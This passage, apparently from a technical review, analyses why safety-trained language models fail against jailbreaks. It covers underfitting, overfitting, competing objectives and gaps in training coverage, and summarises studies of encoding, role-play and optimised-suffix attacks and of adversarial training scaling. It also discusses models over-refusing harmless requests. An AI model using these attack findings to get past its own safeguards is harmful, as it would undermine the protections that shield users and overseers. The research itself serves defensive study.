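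Even the first outcome in the table leaves open whether both behaviours were equally unfinished. To check, the developer can continue the safety fine-tune after H has levelled off and repeat the persistence test at each checkpoint. Suppose that one checkpoint refuses 99% of harmful requests and a later one refuses 99.9%. On 200 test prompts, the first would fail about twice and the second about zero times, so they would look almost the same. If the further training in the persistence test lowers the log-odds of refusing by 3 in both, the first falls to 83% and the second only to 98%. The extra safety fine-tuning would have taught the model something that H couldn't show because it was already near its ceiling. With stock refusals, however, more steps might only make the model more certain of a narrow response, so the developer has to measure the benefit.

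The existing results suggest that both explanations are partly right. When models were trained on different safe answers to the same requests, the same later training eroded their safe behaviour by different amounts, so some of the erosion depends on how the developer does the safety fine-tune. In the six-branch study, however, the safety fine-tune was identical, and the amount of erosion still differed because of the models' earlier training data. A developer who finds heavy erosion therefore can't assume that more safety training will fix it, and should first compare the result with a control behaviour and with a copy of the model that had no safety fine-tune.

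## Underfitting, overfitting and the causes of jailbreaks

Whether more safety training will help a failing model depends on why it fails. If the model underfits, the developer should train it for longer, but if it overfits, they should stop sooner or collect more varied examples.

### What each hypothesis predicts

| Intervention | If the model underfits | If the model overfits | Evidence so far |
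|---|---|---|---|
| More steps on the same data | Failures fall on training prompts and on new ones | Failures fall on training prompts but rise on new ones | In Zbib and colleagues' mixed runs, ALLaM's B halved between steps 50 and 200 while H stayed above 92%, but Llama-3-8B got slightly worse on both rates |
| Stopping earlier | More failures everywhere | Fewer failures on new prompts | In the same study's refusal-only runs, Qwen2.5-7B's B was 18.4% at step 10 and 94.9% at step 100; Pipano and colleagues' DPO summaries were best after one epoch |
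| More varied data | Little help without more steps | Fewer failures on new prompts | Neuwinger and colleagues cut Llama-3.1-8B's ASR from 15.9% to 2.0% with data in 44 languages; Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues found that the amount of data mattered more than its variety |
| Testing on fresh prompts of the same kind | About as many failures as on training prompts | Many more failures than on training prompts | Kasliwal and colleagues' models refused 93% to 100% of new harmful prompts; Wang, Qin and colleagues' models did well on new plain requests and poorly on disguised ones |

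Training time alone can't show which hypothesis is right, since more steps on the same data helped one model and slightly harmed another. The refusal-only runs had no harmless training prompts, so refusing everything fit their data perfectly. That rule works just as well on new harmful prompts, so it doesn't depend on quirks of individual examples, although the runs resemble overfitting in that stopping earlier would have prevented most of the damage.

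Testing on new prompts is the best way to distinguish the hypotheses, because only overfitting should produce a much higher refusal rate on training prompts than on new ones. Kasliwal and colleagues' models refused at least 93% of new harmful prompts, so even if they refused every training prompt, the gap was at most 7 percentage points.

Refusals of harmless prompts are harder to interpret. After the selected training in the Arabic study, Qwen2.5-7B refused 18.6% of the harmless test prompts, which came from a different collection than the harmless training examples. A developer can't tell whether underfitting, overfitting or the difference between the collections caused these refusals without knowing how many of the harmless training examples the model also refused.

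### The case for underfitting

Many jailbreaks work only some of the time, as we would expect if the model had partly learned to refuse. In *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, the 8B model sometimes failed on nearly half of the disguised requests but always failed on only five. Raising a model's refusal rate on a request from 90% to 99% requires its log-odds of refusing to increase by 2.4, while raising it from 1% to 99% requires an increase of 9.2. More training of the same sort could plausibly produce the smaller increase.

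Safety training also tends to change a model's predictions very little late in an answer. Jain et al. and Bach et al. both made models safer just by amplifying the changes that safety training had already made.

The weak point of the underfitting explanation is that underfitting means failing to learn the pattern in the training data. If Meta's safety data contained no disguised requests, a model that refuses most disguised requests has done better than its data required. Exaggerating a change also differs from training for longer, because training may stop making progress once the loss is close to zero.

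### The case for overfitting

Models can fit refusals almost perfectly and still learn the wrong rule, as the fixed-refusal run by Wang, Hu and colleagues showed. Xue and colleagues' experiment with rewritten prompts, such as the one about opening a filing cabinet legally, suggests that models can refuse because of surface features that remain when the harm is gone. Refusals also transfer poorly in some tests, such as the one in Arabizi.

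Wang, Qin and colleagues connect these observations through a result from research on distribution shift, which they state informally as

error on new kinds of prompt ≤ error on training kinds + distance between the two + a constant

where the distance depends on how the model represents the prompts internally. They plotted the internal activity of their refusal-trained model. Plain harmful requests were clearly separate from helpful instructions, but disguised harmful requests overlapped with the helpful ones. In models from two other safety methods, which train the internal representations directly, all the harmful requests were separate. The researchers argue that a direct refusal is so easy to learn that the model relies on superficial shortcuts. The plots fit that explanation, but they would look much the same if the model had simply never seen a disguised request.

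Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues also raise the possibility of overfitting, because the preferred answers in safety data are often similar refusals. Llama-3.1-70B became the safest of their four models and the most prone to over-refusal. Its answers to open-ended questions also came to share much less wording with the reference answers, although its multiple-choice accuracy held steady. The training seems to have changed how the model writes as well as what it refuses.

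### One model with both errors

A single bad rule can make a model refuse harmless requests and answer harmful ones. Suppose a developer trains a model on plain harmful requests, which all contain alarming words, and on plain harmless requests, which contain none. The model learns to refuse any request that contains an alarming word.

| Request | In training? | Alarming words? | Correct response | Model's response |
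|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful | Yes | Yes | Refuse | Refuses |
| Plain harmless | Yes | No | Answer | Answers |
| Harmless but alarming | No | Yes | Answer | Refuses |
| Disguised harmful | No | No | Refuse | Answers |

The model makes no errors on its training prompts or on new prompts of the same two kinds. Training it longer would only reinforce the rule. Stopping earlier might lead it to answer more of the harmless requests that sound alarming, but it wouldn't teach the model to refuse disguised harmful ones. To rule out the shortcut, the developer has to add examples from the bottom two rows.

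Real models also make both errors, as Llama-3.1-8B did after SFT in the study by Nguyen and colleagues. A developer who adds only one of the missing kinds of request may reduce one error but increase the other, as happened in the self-mined study when the training included only disguised harmful requests.

### Competing objectives and mismatched generalization

Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, explain jailbreaks without relying on either underfitting or overfitting. They propose two causes.

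- **Competing objectives:** developers train a model to continue text plausibly, to follow instructions and to be safe. Some prompts set the first two aims against the third.
- **Mismatched generalization:** a model learns abilities from a vast range of text, while its safety training covers a much narrower range. It can therefore understand a request of a kind on which it never learned to refuse.

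To test the account, the researchers took 32 harmful prompts from OpenAI's and Anthropic's own safety testing and put them to GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, leading models at the time. With the prompts unaltered, GPT-4 gave an on-topic answer to one and Claude to none. The researchers then rewrote the prompts under test conditions based on the two causes, along with some already in circulation. For every prompt, at least one of 28 conditions got an on-topic answer from each model. On 317 new prompts, at least one of the three most successful conditions got an on-topic answer to 96% from GPT-4 and 99% from Claude. The researchers labelled the replies by hand but didn't grade their accuracy, so some of the answers may have been of little use.

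The models had therefore learned to refuse these requests in their plain form, which underfitting does not easily explain. They failed to refuse when the same requests came with a conflicting instruction or in an unfamiliar form.

The evidence for competing objectives comes from small changes to the conflicting instructions. When a prompt included a harmless-looking instruction that made a refusal awkward, GPT-4 answered 22% of the prompts, compared with 6% for a neutral instruction of the same type. When the prompt restricted the wording of the reply, GPT-4 answered 25%, compared with none with the restrictions reversed. Both differences are in the direction that competing objectives would predict, but with only 32 prompts, they amount to seven answers against two and eight against none.

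Comparing GPT-4 with the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo helps illustrate mismatched generalization. When Wei and colleagues wrote the requests in an unusual text encoding, GPT-4 gave on-topic answers to 34% of them. GPT-3.5 Turbo did so for only 3%, and 91% of its replies were unclear, mostly because it couldn't read the encoding. GPT-4 was less safe here because it was more capable. The researchers conclude that larger models won't solve the problem by themselves, since any new ability may be one that the safety data don't cover. They call for "safety-capability parity", which means safety mechanisms as sophisticated as the model they protect.

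They also argue that more scale won't remove competing objectives, because the conflict is built into what the developer trains for. InstructGPT's training, for example, penalized moving away from an earlier model and rewarded continuing to predict ordinary text well.

A standard result about reinforcement learning helps explain why. If the trainer maximises the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the starting model, the best possible solution is

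p(answer) ∝ p_start(answer) × e^(reward / β)

Suppose the only choices are a refusal and a harmful answer, and the refusal's reward is higher by 6β. Training then multiplies the odds of a refusal by e⁶, or about 403, on every prompt. If the starting model would refuse a plain request 2% of the time, the trained model refuses it 89% of the time. If a conflicting instruction lowers the starting model's chance of refusing to one in a million, the trained model refuses only 0.04% of the time. More steps or examples wouldn't help, because the optimiser has already found the best solution and the reward was correct for both prompts. The developer would have to increase the reward gap or weaken the penalty. Real training doesn't reach this solution, but the example shows that a model can finish learning its objective and still be easy to jailbreak.

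Claude v1.3 also had both errors. There was evidence that Anthropic had trained it to refuse harmful role-play, and every role-play condition failed against it. But it also refused a harmless control prompt under those conditions, and each of the 32 harmful prompts succeeded under at least one other condition. Kutasov and colleagues found a related problem in a much later Claude model. Training on cases like those in the test improved its test score but not its results in separate audits.

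Wei and colleagues could use the models only through a chat interface, and they call the confirmation of their account indirect. Their most successful conditions combined both causes, so those results can't show which one mattered more. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025), which extends their work, still treats the two causes as a hypothesis and says the reasons safeguards fail are not understood well enough.

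### Why missing cases are a separate problem

Mismatched generalization is a failure of coverage, which we can separate from underfitting and overfitting by splitting a model's error rate on shifted prompts into three parts:

E_shifted = E_train + (E_new − E_train) + (E_shifted − E_new)

Here E_train is the error rate on training prompts, E_new the rate on new prompts of the same kind, and E_shifted the rate on prompts of a different kind. Underfitting makes E_train large, and overfitting in the classical sense makes E_new − E_train large. Cases missing from the training data make E_shifted − E_new large. The invented models from the first section divide as follows.

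| Condition | Training error | Gap to new prompts | Gap to shifted prompts | Error on shifted prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Underfitting | 30 points | 1 point | 14 points | 45% |
| Overfitting | 1 point | 24 points | 15 points | 40% |
| Good fit, narrow coverage | 1 point | 1 point | 58 points | 60% |

The usual remedies for underfitting and overfitting don't address the 58-point gap. More steps or a larger model can reduce the training error, but that is already only one point. More examples of the same kind can reduce the gap between training prompts and new ones by making it harder for the model to rely on quirks of individual examples. However, even a million more plain English requests may not teach the model anything about Swahili.

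Calling this overfitting to plain English might lead a developer to stop training earlier, when the model needs different examples.

### Adversarial training against stronger attackers

Developers often respond to jailbreaks with adversarial training. They attack the current model, add the successful attacks to the training data with the correct responses, and repeat. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) asked whether this can keep up with attackers who also use more compute.

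They worked mainly with classifiers, which label a text instead of writing a reply. Using classifiers let them compare very small models with large ones, and a program can check whether a label is wrong. They used Pythia models with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion. The six tasks included detecting spam, comparing two passwords and choosing the less harmful of two replies. An attack added a short string of tokens to the input and succeeded if the model's label changed from correct to wrong.

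Each round of adversarial training worked like this:

1. The researchers attacked the current model on 200 training examples.
2. They added the attacked examples to a growing pool.
3. They trained the model on 1,000 examples, some from the pool and some unaltered.
4. They saved a checkpoint and started the next round.

Within five rounds, the attack success rate (ASR) on several tasks fell from above 90% to below 20%. Further rounds brought ASR below 5% for models of every size, while accuracy on unaltered examples usually held steady or improved. Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach a given ASR but more total compute, because each round used more.

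A developer who stopped after five rounds would have missed much of the improvement, but the falling curves don't by themselves show underfitting. Every round brought new examples aimed at the current model's weaknesses, so more rounds meant more varied data as well as more steps, and the experiment can't separate the effects of the two.

The tests on changed attacks suggest that coverage mattered. The researchers trained models against strings at the end of the input and then moved the strings. When the string came 90% of the way through the input, large models kept most of their resistance, while small ones improved more slowly or stopped improving. When it came at the start, no model reliably resisted it. Resistance carried over well from a stronger attack to a weaker one, but much less in the other direction. Canale, who reanalysed the public data, found that training against random strings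 never brought a stronger attack's ASR down to the 10% target, and that the lowest rates were 15% to 35%.

To compare attackers with defenders, Howe and colleagues calculated how much computing power an attacker needs for an ASR of 2%. Call this A, and let D be the amount already spent on adversarial training. Over the range they tested,

A ≈ c × D^s

where c and s are constants for each model size. If s were 1, doubling the spending on defence would double the cost of attack. It was below 1 for every size in their main comparison, on the spam task. With an invented s of 0.5, the defender would have to spend four times as much to double the attacker's cost and 100 times as much to raise it tenfold. However, the attacker pays A for every example and the defender pays D only once, so a low s doesn't mean that defence costs more overall.

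When compute is measured as a share of what each model's original training used, larger models needed less adversarial training to force the attacker to use a given amount. Howe and colleagues suggest that defenders could eventually gain the advantage if this trend continues.

Canale's reanalysis quantifies the trend for one fixed attack. The computing power needed to bring ASR on the spam task under 10% grew as model size to the power 0.60 (95% interval 0.42 to 0.78). The largest of the eight models was about 340 times the size of the smallest and needed about 33 times as much computing power. As a share of the computing power used in the original training, the requirement fell from about 0.3% for the smallest model to 0.03% for the largest. The smallest models trained for up to 60 rounds and the largest for 5, which may have inflated the figures for small models.

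More adversarial training therefore narrows the gap for attacks like those in training, but an attacker who uses more compute can reopen it, and a different form of attack can bypass much of the training. Whether the same rates apply to chatbots is unknown. Howe and colleagues didn't adversarially train any models that write replies. They did attack existing Qwen2.5 chat models and found the larger ones more resistant.

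### Fine-tuned and preference-trained models

If the training method determined how well refusals hold up, a developer could make them hold up better by changing the method and keeping the same data. In *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models*, Meade, Patel and Reddy (2025) compared 13 open models. Six had been trained for safety with reinforcement learning or DPO, and the other seven had not. The researchers also fine-tuned several models themselves.

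On plain harmful requests, some of the models with only SFT looked about as safe as the preference-trained ones. The researchers then added text that a program had optimised to make a particular model comply, and measured the change

ΔASR = ASR with the added text − ASR without it

counting any negative result as zero. After 100 steps of optimisation, ΔASR was at least 40 points for several SFT models and zero for two preference-trained ones, Llama-2-7B-Chat and Starling-7B-β. Even after up to 24 hours of optimisation against Llama-2-13B-Chat, the average ΔASR for that model was only 4 points, or one of the 25 test requests.

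The researchers made one of the SFT models by fine-tuning the base version of Llama-2-7B on answers written by Llama-2-7B-Chat. On average, this model gave fewer harmful answers to plain requests than Starling-7B-β, but it was among the models with a ΔASR of at least 40. It had learned to refuse like Llama-2-7B-Chat without acquiring the same resistance to attack.

Text optimised on the 25 requests also worked on many new ones, including some on subjects not in the original set, such as hate speech. This fits the idea that the SFT models relied on the same fragile mechanism across topics. If they had memorised a separate cue for each topic, we would expect the text to work less well on new subjects.

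The comparison doesn't show that preference training caused the difference. Several of the preference-trained models had also been tested extensively by people trying to make them fail, so their developers may have had better data on attacks. Meade and colleagues also ran a controlled test, training a 1.3-billion-parameter model with SFT and a copy with DPO on the same dataset. The DPO version was as easy to attack as the SFT one. They suspect that the model or the dataset was too small for DPO to work well, and they acknowledge that data and scale may matter independently of the training method.

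Like Nguyen and colleagues' result for ORPO, the comparison gives developers a reason to try preference training but doesn't separate its effect from the effect of better data.

### Which explanation fits which failure

| Failure | Best-supported explanation | Main reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Occasional harmful answers to requests that the model usually refuses | Underfitting | The training data may not have included such requests |
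| Continuing a harmful answer that has already begun | Missing cases | Exaggerating the existing training also helps, which points to underfitting |
| Refusing harmless requests that look alarming | A shortcut that the training data allowed | Similarity to harmful requests isn't always the only difference between test prompts |
| Answering harmful requests in a new language or disguise | Missing cases | Models can often refuse such requests on some tries |
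| Following a conflicting instruction instead of refusing | Competing objectives | The direct tests used 32 prompts and models from 2023 |
| Losing refusals after later training | Undetermined | In the experiment by Lu and colleagues, models with the same safety fine-tune eroded by different amounts |

Classical overfitting is the least supported explanation for jailbreaks. It predicts that models will refuse their training prompts but fail on many new prompts of the same kind, and safety-trained models usually do well on those. The broader claim that models learn shortcuts has much better support, but shortcuts persist because the training data contain too few cases that contradict them, so the remedy is the same as for missing cases.

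Underfitting is more convincing as an explanation for unreliable refusals. It can also occur alongside a coverage gap. This may be why the model that Lyu and colleagues trained to recover from harmful openings still sometimes failed on openings of the same length as those it was trained on.

The experiment that would settle more of this is a controlled one that varies training time, the amount of data and the variety of data separately. None of the studies described here does all three while also measuring errors on training prompts, new prompts of the same kind and shifted prompts. The researchers would start from a base model with no safety training and build four training sets:

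| | One phrasing in one language | Many phrasings and languages |
|---|---|---|
| **1,000 different requests** | Small and narrow | Small and varied |
| **10,000 different requests** | Large and narrow | Large and varied |

Half the requests in each set would be harmful, and the other half would be closely matched but harmless. The researchers would train on each set with three random seeds, for 12 runs in total. Every run would take the same number of steps and continue well after the loss had levelled off. At every checkpoint, they would measure H and B on all three groups of prompts, with repeated sampling. The shifted prompts would use phrasings and languages absent from all four sets.

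If errors on training prompts and new prompts were both still falling late in the runs, the earlier checkpoints had underfitted. If errors on new prompts of the same kind rose during training on the small sets but not the large ones, the models had overfitted. If only the varied sets reduced errors on shifted prompts, the other sets had covered too few kinds of prompts. To test for competing objectives, the researchers could include conflicting instructions in the varied sets and repeat those runs using reinforcement learning with a strong and a weak KL penalty. Failures that disappeared only under the weak penalty would be evidence that the objective had prevented the model from learning to refuse.
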